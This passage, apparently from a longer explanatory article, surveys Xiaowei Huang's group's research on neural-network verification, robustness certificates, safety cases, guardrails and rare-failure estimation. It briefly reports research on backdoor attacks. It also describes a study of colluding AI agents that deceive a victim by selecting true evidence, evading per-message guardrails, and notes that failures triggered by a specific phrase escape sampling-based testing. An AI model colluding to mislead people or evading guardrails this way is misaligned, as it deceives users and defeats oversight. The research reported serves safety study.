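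Jin and colleagues also added the correlation term to the training objective, so that training would reduce the correlation between neurons. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the error of a slimmed-down VGG16 fell from 13.0% to 12.4%. On MNIST, the same design's error rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. Most of the changes were about as large as the stated uncertainty of half a percentage point. In a slimmed-down VGG19 on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation halved, from 0.348 to 0.172, but error fell only from 11.6% to 11.4%.

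### From generalisation to robustness

Jin next applied the idea to adversarial examples. Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. This is among the most effective defences known, but the robustness often carries over poorly from training images to new ones.

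Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, derived a PAC-Bayesian bound for adversarial training, again with a determinant term for each layer. This time they treated the weights as random quantities and estimated how they vary together, instead of using the cosine similarity of the trained values. The full correlation matrix is too big to use in training. A layer connecting 512 units to 512 others has 262,144 weights, so its matrix has nearly 69 billion entries. They replaced it with a 512 by 512 matrix calculated from the previous layer's outputs, and penalised correlations in the smaller matrix.

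The table gives results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Attacks can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD is a standard attack, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. The last column gives the difference between training and test accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Training–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
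| Adversarial training | 82.41% | 52.77% | 47.1% | 9.56 points |
| With a penalty of 0.1 | 83.65% | 55.11% | 48.3% | 6.39 points |
| With a penalty of 0.3 | 82.89% | 54.24% | 46.5% | 5.12 points |

The smaller penalty improved every measure and increased training time by about 19%. The larger one narrowed the gap further, consistent with the theory, but the network did worse under AutoAttack than with no penalty. Part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the training images, so a smaller gap does not always mean a more robust network. The penalty also improved most of the rival training methods that Jin and colleagues combined it with, usually by one or two points.

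Both papers were joint work with Huang and Yi, but their mathematics comes from statistical learning theory and draws little on the group's verifiers. Like the earlier work, they aim for a guarantee, but of a different kind. If a bound limits a network's average error on road signs to 5%, the network could still misclassify one sign in twenty, and the bound doesn't identify which. A proof of local robustness, by contrast, covers every small change to one particular photograph.

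### Certificates for language models

After the PhD, Jin worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then became a lecturer at Exeter in July 2024. Mu joined Exeter a month later, and together they have begun working on guarantees for single inputs to large language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving that a model's answer will stay the same after a certain number of word substitutions. The first author, Zixia Wang, is Mu's PhD student. Mu led the project, and Huang was not involved.

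CluCERT uses randomised smoothing, a technique that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues made popular for images in 2019. A language model first picks out the most informative words of the text. The program then makes 1,000 variants, each time keeping a random selection of these words and replacing the others with synonyms. It groups the variants by meaning, keeps only the largest group, has the model label each variant in it, and returns the most common label.

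The guarantee comes from counting the variants that an attacker's change cannot affect. Suppose a text has ten words, each variant keeps three, and an attacker changes one of the ten. Of the 120 ways to choose three words from ten, 84 leave out the changed word, so at most 30% of the votes can change. If there are two possible labels and the winner had 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 60% and still wins. If the attacker changes two words, only 56 of the 120 selections avoid both, and over half the votes could change, so the certificate in this case covers only one substitution. Because the program samples variants instead of trying them all, the result holds with 95% confidence.

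Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on GPT-3.5, by then an old model, with 2,000 examples from each dataset. For film reviews, the certificates covered an average of 1.58 word substitutions, compared with 1.24 and 1.38 for two earlier methods, RanMASK and SelfDenoise. The average was 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. CluCERT was also 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise. However, few attackers would limit themselves to changing one or two words. In a separate test on the open model Vicuna, an attack called TextBugger still changed the label of 41.3% of film reviews.

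The proof also makes the demanding assumption that two texts with the same kept words lead to the same variant. If the program replaces the other words with synonyms, an attacker who changes one of them may change its synonyms too. The formula then multiplies the possible shift in votes by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes the certificate larger, and if the value is too low, the certificate overstates the model's robustness.

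There is independent evidence that certificates of this type can fail. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested RanMASK and SelfDenoise on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. On film reviews, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates. *CertMoE* attributes the failures to the router, since a changed word can send the text to different sub-networks. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a smoothing proof treats the model as a black box and should hold whatever happens inside. The experiments did not include CluCERT, but it is similar enough that it should be tested in the same way.

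Jin still works with Huang. In 2025 they and Yi published a paper on reconciling accuracy with certified robustness in classifiers that use smoothing. Jin has also begun studying "overthinking" attacks, which exploit weaknesses in how efficiently generative models reason.

### Verified explanations at Stanford

Wu submitted an Oxford thesis on robustness guarantees in October 2019 and stayed in Kwiatkowska's group as a postdoc, working on explanations for language-processing networks. Wu then moved to Stanford to work with Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. Stanford describes Barrett as an early pioneer of SMT solving and neural network verification.

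Wu developed VeriX there. It explains a network's decision with a proof (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023). A verified explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels. If those features are held fixed, the label stays the same however the other features vary within stated bounds. The method by Sun and colleagues described earlier, which ranks pixels by hiding them, has a similar purpose but gives no such guarantee.

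VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the label could change if that pixel and all those already set aside varied by up to a chosen amount ε while the rest stayed fixed. If the label can't change, VeriX sets the pixel aside as irrelevant. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation. The pixels in the final explanation are enough to fix the label, and none of them can be dropped. A different order might have given a smaller set, but finding the smallest usually takes too much computation.

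Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, improved the method in three main ways and called the result VeriX+:

- It chooses a better order. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary by itself and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the score of the current label. Pixels that can do little damage come first, so that it can set more of them aside.
- It checks pixels in batches. If half the pixels are irrelevant together, one check is enough for all of them. Otherwise VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again. With eight pixels this takes two checks if all are irrelevant and 11 if all matter, compared with eight checks one by one.
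- It tries the likeliest wrong labels first. If the label can change at all, it will usually change to one of these, and the verifier can stop early.

VeriX+ made explanations 38% smaller on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and cut the time to produce them by 90% on MNIST. For one traffic sign, the explanation shrank from 276 pixels to 117. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX+ to aircraft taxiing and to judging the sentiment of texts, and used the explanations to help detect misclassified inputs.

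If the verifier can't settle a check, VeriX+ keeps the pixels being checked in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than it needs to be. The explanation also depends on ε, since a pixel that is irrelevant when it can vary by 5% may be essential when it can vary by 20%.

This work draws on both of Wu's research groups. Its definition of an explanation comes partly from a 2021 paper by Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues. La Malfa had written with Wu and Kwiatkowska at Oxford the year before. The proofs depend on constraint solvers and other verifiers like those Barrett's group builds, rather than on the game searches in Wu's Oxford papers. Wu also co-wrote the 2024 paper on Marabou 2.0, a network verifier from Barrett, Guy Katz (another of Reluplex's creators) and many others.

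### Ruan and Sun

Ruan stayed closest to the group's original methods. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extended DeepGO, the group's verifier based on Lipschitz constants. The paper came from Ruan's group at Exeter, and Huang and his PhD student Peipei Xu were co-authors.

Their program, DeepAgn, also handles recurrent networks. Copying such a network once for each step of a fixed-length sequence unrolls it into an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues added dummy units that carry later inputs forward unchanged until the step that uses them. They proved that the unrolled network has a Lipschitz constant, so the same search works on it. To find how far an input can safely change, DeepAgn repeats the search at different distances, halving the range of possible answers each time.

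DeepAgn only needs the network's output scores, so it can analyse a network whose weights are secret. Without the weights, the Lipschitz constant is harder to determine, so DeepAgn estimates it during the run, as DeepGO could. A search that stops early can therefore still report a wrong bound. DeepAgn also keeps DeepGO's nested searches, so the computation required still rises steeply as more input values vary.

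Ruan's group has since turned to text and statistical methods, much like Jin's and Mu's. In 2023 it published *TextVerifier*, on robustness guarantees for text classifiers. In 2024 it published *CROWD*, on certified defence against backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model.

Sun moved further from the group's work on neural networks, towards the security of ordinary software. In 2023 Norbert Tihanyi, Sun, Lucas Cordeiro and others proposed combining language models with formal verification to make "self-healing" software. This approach is closer to Kroening's work on checking C programs than to any of Huang's. Sun also led the testing and verification of source code in two British projects on airborne software, SECT-AIR and AUTOSAC. A 2024 paper on debugging neural networks, which he wrote mostly with researchers outside the old group, is closer to DeepConcolic.

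Several of the others still write together. In 2024 Dong, Mu, Jin, Zhao, Ruan, Huang and three more colleagues published a position paper on guardrails, the filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. They argued that developers need to design these filters systematically.

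## How the work spread, 2018 to 2026

One of the earliest ways the work spread was through Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose staff had helped write the group's first paper on coverage criteria. Huang's staff page, *Professor Xiaowei Huang*, lists three Dstl contracts. Two were for test metrics for AI, running from May 2018 to March 2020 and from October 2019 to March 2021. The third, from October 2020 to October 2022, was for the safety of an autonomous underwater vehicle.

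Dstl contributed researchers as well as money. James Sharp co-wrote seven papers from 2019 to 2021 on the University of Liverpool's list, and Alec Banks and Victoria Cox co-wrote later ones. In one of the seven, Sun, Sharp, Huang and others tested a system that tracks vehicles in aerial images, each covering about 35 square kilometres. Later work on such systems distinguished robustness (the system keeps working when its input is disturbed) from resilience (it recovers after a failure). A tracker that loses a car in one frame may find it again in the next, so a wrong label need not lead to an accident, and judging how much it matters requires looking at the whole system.

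### A safety case for an underwater vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain requires one for nuclear energy, for example. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues proposed a framework for systems that contain neural networks. It starts from partial knowledge gained during development, adds data from operation, and makes the most pessimistic prediction consistent with both.

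In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Yi Dong, Wei Huang and colleagues (2021) then worked through the part of a safety case that concerns an underwater vehicle's neural network. The vehicle inspects pipelines and cables, avoids obstacles and docks by itself, and the network labels objects in its camera images. Banks and Cox were co-authors, as were Xiaowei Huang and Sen Wang, who had both worked on DLV.

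Dong and colleagues first listed what could go wrong in the vehicle and drew a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of single parts combine into an accident. In one branch, the network mislabels an object, the steering software receives wrong information, and the vehicle comes too close to the structure it is inspecting. Given a tolerable accident rate at the top of the tree, one can work down to a tolerable rate of mislabelling. They then estimated the actual rate in four steps:

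1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is narrower than the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, so all inputs in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, using a dataset that represents expected use.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong. Local robustness is a yes-or-no property, but this is a proportion.
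4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its likelihood and add up the results.

As a formula, with Opᵢ for the likelihood of cell i and λᵢ for its error rate,

probability of misclassification = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Suppose three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs, and the network's error rates in them are 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Weighting each error rate by its cell's share of inputs gives 0.07% + 0.25% + 1% = 1.32%. A plain average would be about 7%, because it would give the rare, difficult cell as much weight as the common, easy one.

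Dong and colleagues tried the method on points in a square, including a dataset that Siemens set as a public challenge. They used 250 by 250 cells for the Siemens dataset.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.52% |

They attributed the lower estimates to the robustness of these networks. But if the test points come from the distribution of expected use, the ordinary test error is already a direct estimate of the same probability, and it is higher in all three rows. A likely reason for the gap is that the method takes the network's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled example, so it counts no error when the network gets a whole cell wrong. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation. The stated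 margin of uncertainty doesn't cover the gap. For the Siemens data, the upper confidence limit was 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%.

The vehicle's pictures have 196,608 values each, far too many to divide into cells, so Dong and colleagues trained another neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers. They estimated how common different pictures are in this smaller space, then checked a random sample of small regions around known pictures. The estimates stabilized as they sampled more regions, and adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate.

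In this paper, the underwater vehicle ran only in simulation, although Huang's page at the University of Liverpool describes these safety cases as validated on real systems, including that vehicle. The physical robot was a ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warned that such a loss could outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable overall.

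The top of the fault tree also lacked a numerical safety target. Dong and colleagues suggested that the vehicle should be at least as safe as human divers or remote operators, but noted that data on human performance may be lacking. Without a target, no one can tell from an estimated error rate whether the vehicle is safe enough.

According to the University of Liverpool's *News* page, the method won Wei Huang, then Xiaowei Huang's PhD student, the award for the most original approach in the Siemens challenge, which drew 32 teams from 15 countries. The work also won the best paper award at the AISafety workshop in 2021, but Xiaowei Huang co-chaired that workshop series, so the Siemens award is better evidence of outside interest.

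### A survey, a textbook, workshops and standards

The group also spread its view of the field through *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which first came out in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2020. Huang wrote it with Kroening, Ruan, Sun, Wu, Sharp, Yi and a PhD student, Emese Thamo. It puts verification, testing, attacks and defences, and interpretability in one framework, although researchers in these areas often published in different places.

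Huang, Jin and Ruan followed it with a textbook, *Machine Learning Safety*, which Springer published at the end of 2022. According to Huang's page, the book had more than 64,000 "accesses" as of October 2026 and is used in courses worldwide. An access can be anything from a glance at one chapter to a term's reading, so the figure is a better measure of reach than of influence.

Huang also reports on his page that he has co-chaired two workshop series, SafeAI and AISafety, every year since 2019, though the page's dated list of these workshops stops at 2022. The workshops run alongside AAAI and IJCAI, two of the largest AI conferences. Workshop organisers help decide which problems get attention, but credit for the work presented belongs to its authors.

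Huang contributes to a joint committee on AI standards in aviation, known as G-34 at the American body SAE and WG-114 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The most specific item about this work on Huang's page is a talk to the committee in June 2022, "Is Deep Learning Certifiable at all?" The subject suits the group, since its main coverage criterion adapts one already used in aviation. But Huang's page doesn't list any particular clause in a standard as the group's work.

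### Why the programme changed

Huang describes the research since 2017 as four stages, each a response to the limits of the one before. The first was exact verification, the "gold standard", but it is NP-hard and doesn't scale to the networks that companies use. Huang's team then turned to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which remained too loose for large models. The third stage used randomised smoothing and conformal prediction to give statistical guarantees, which Huang calls "the practical sweet spot". The current stage covers language models, image generators and AI agents.

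Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of candidates that is likely to contain the right one. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each, the developer calculates how poorly the model's scores fit the correct answer, then takes the 90th smallest value as a cutoff. For a new input, the list includes every answer whose value is at or below the cutoff, and it contains the correct answer with at least 90% probability. The method scales because the calculation does not depend on the size of the model.

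Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for each input. Huang's page also describes conformal prediction this way, but that method's usual guarantee is an average over inputs. The lists could be right 99% of the time for easy inputs and 60% of the time for hard ones, and still be right 90% of the time overall. The guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the 99 examples.

Talks from the time support the broad outline of Huang's account. In *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning*, Huang (2021) told a British defence research workshop in November 2021 that adversarial examples are inherent to deep learning. Huang argued that since nobody can eliminate the errors, researchers should aim for an acceptable level of safety and consider how people will use the system. A year later, in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, Huang (2022) named two limits of verification besides scale.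 It deals mostly with robustness, and it treats a network's values as fixed, whereas most problems in machine learning are statistical.

The four stages overlapped. Zhao and colleagues were already estimating probabilities in 2020, the year of Jin's first paper on bounds. Work on verification also continued, and Huang's page lists new papers on it as late as 2025. Some of these describe ways to make verification easier, such as training networks whose structure suits a verifier.

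### Language models and agents

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Huang, Ruan, Jin, Mu and 13 others posted *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*. They asked how far methods for checking software and smaller networks could carry over to language models. These methods fit language models awkwardly. Local robustness, for example, requires a correct label and a measure of distance between inputs, but a request for advice has many acceptable answers, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

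The 2024 position paper on guardrails was more practical. Huang's reasoning, given in slides in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, is that language models are hard to analyse from the inside, so they need protection while they run. Huang calls for experts from several disciplines to decide what a guardrail should enforce, for verification and testing of the guardrail itself, and for attention to the whole system where requirements conflict. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of a drug overdose would stop some dangerous requests, but it would also turn away a parent who needs help.

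Colluding agents pose another difficulty for such filters. In a paper that won an award at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, Jinwei Hu, Xinmiao Huang, Xiaowei Huang and others described agents that work together to mislead a victim using only true pieces of evidence. A guardrail that checks each message for false statements would miss this, because the agents deceive by choosing which evidence to present.

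Huang's largest current project is RobustifAI, which aims to make generative AI more dependable by combining neural networks with logic and formal verification. It started on 1 June 2025 and is planned to run for 36 months on a budget of €9.3 million (Hebrew University, 2025). Liverpool coordinates 18 partners, including Siemens, Thales and Collins Aerospace. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *RobustifAI* page, the project covers technical, operational and user robustness, with a test case for each: cybersecurity, autonomous driving and robots that help care for patients.

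Guy Katz of Hebrew University, who co-created DLV's early rival Reluplex, is also taking part, so the project includes researchers from two competing lines of work. The consortium is good evidence of Huang's standing among European researchers and companies, but weaker evidence that anyone has adopted the group's tools, since a consortium can form to work on a shared problem.

Huang also has a grant through the Alignment Project, a funding programme led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The grant supports work to estimate how often AI agents fail in rare ways, such as deceiving people or complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Huang's staff page lists what appears to be the same grant as running from March 2026 to February 2027.

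Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure rare failures. If an agent fails once in a million runs, a tester who makes a million random runs still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

Subset simulation, the technique named in the grant's title, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester scores how close each run comes to failure, keeps the worst tenth, and generates new runs from those. The worst tenth of the new runs becomes the next starting point, and so on until some runs actually fail. Six such levels give

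1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

About 6,000 runs, 1,000 at each level, can give a rough estimate that would otherwise take millions of runs. Dong and colleagues used a closely related method to find rare errors in their image regions.

The method estimates the probability of failure from a sample of runs, so it doesn't prove that an untried run will succeed. The estimate also depends on an assumed mix of inputs, and may not hold against an attacker who deliberately looks for the worst one. The method also needs a score that worsens as a run gets closer to failure. If an agent behaves perfectly until a certain phrase makes it fail, there are no near misses to follow. A verifier that proves local robustness, by contrast, rules out failure for every input in the region it checks, however unlikely. Dong and colleagues defended the weaker aim by arguing that every practical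 application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level.

### Evidence from outside the group

Huang's page lists more than 10,700 citations as of October 2026, over 970 of them to the DLV paper. These counts show that many researchers know the work, but they don't distinguish methods that build on DLV from papers that only list it among early verifiers. The page also describes DLV, DeepConcolic, TrustAI and testRNN as "widely used" tools that the team maintains, but it doesn't name users or give the dates of recent updates.

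A stricter test is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. In 2026 a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, none from Oxford or Liverpool. Neither university had an entry among the seven tools ranked in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

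α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, won both times. The team had already won four years in a row when Wyllie (2024) reported on it in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, so it has now won six in a row. The tool bounds each unit's output between straight lines. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output can't rise above the line from 0 (at −1) to 3 (at 3). The tool passes these limits through the whole network to bound the final scores. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and tries again. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once.

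This approach draws little on the group's searches through input space. The descriptions of the 13 tools in 2026 don't name DLV, DeepGO or DeepGame as a starting point. Solver-based verification continues in the competition with NeuralSAT, a George Mason University tool that came fourth and uses the same framework as modern SMT solvers such as Z3. The entry most like the group's black-box methods is SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and searches near the extremes. It came twelfth, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are not sound.

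The absence of the group's tools from the competition doesn't by itself prove that its work had little influence. Katz and Barrett's verifier Marabou, which comes from an influential line of work, didn't compete in 2025 or 2026 either. The rules also discourage tools like DLV, because one wrong "safe" verdict cancels out 15 correct answers. And a high rank no longer requires years of development. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Still, the methods that now lead in speed and scale came from other groups.

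Some of Britain's other work on verification didn't grow from Huang's, either. At Imperial College London, Alessio Lomuscio's group developed Venus, which encodes a ReLU network as an optimisation problem and uses dependencies between units to reduce the number of cases. Elena Botoeva, who worked on Venus, is now at the University of Kent, where she and Max Peeperkorn built Bright, the British tool that came seventh in 2026. Bright uses the same kind of bound propagation as α,β-CROWN.

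Kwiatkowska's research at Oxford also continued independently of Huang. With Wicker and others, she studied guarantees for Bayesian neural networks, which have probability distributions in place of fixed weights. A guarantee for such a network has to cover the uncertainty in the weights as well as changes to the input. This work shares its origins with Huang's, but it also follows from the probabilistic model checking that Kwiatkowska was doing long before DLV.
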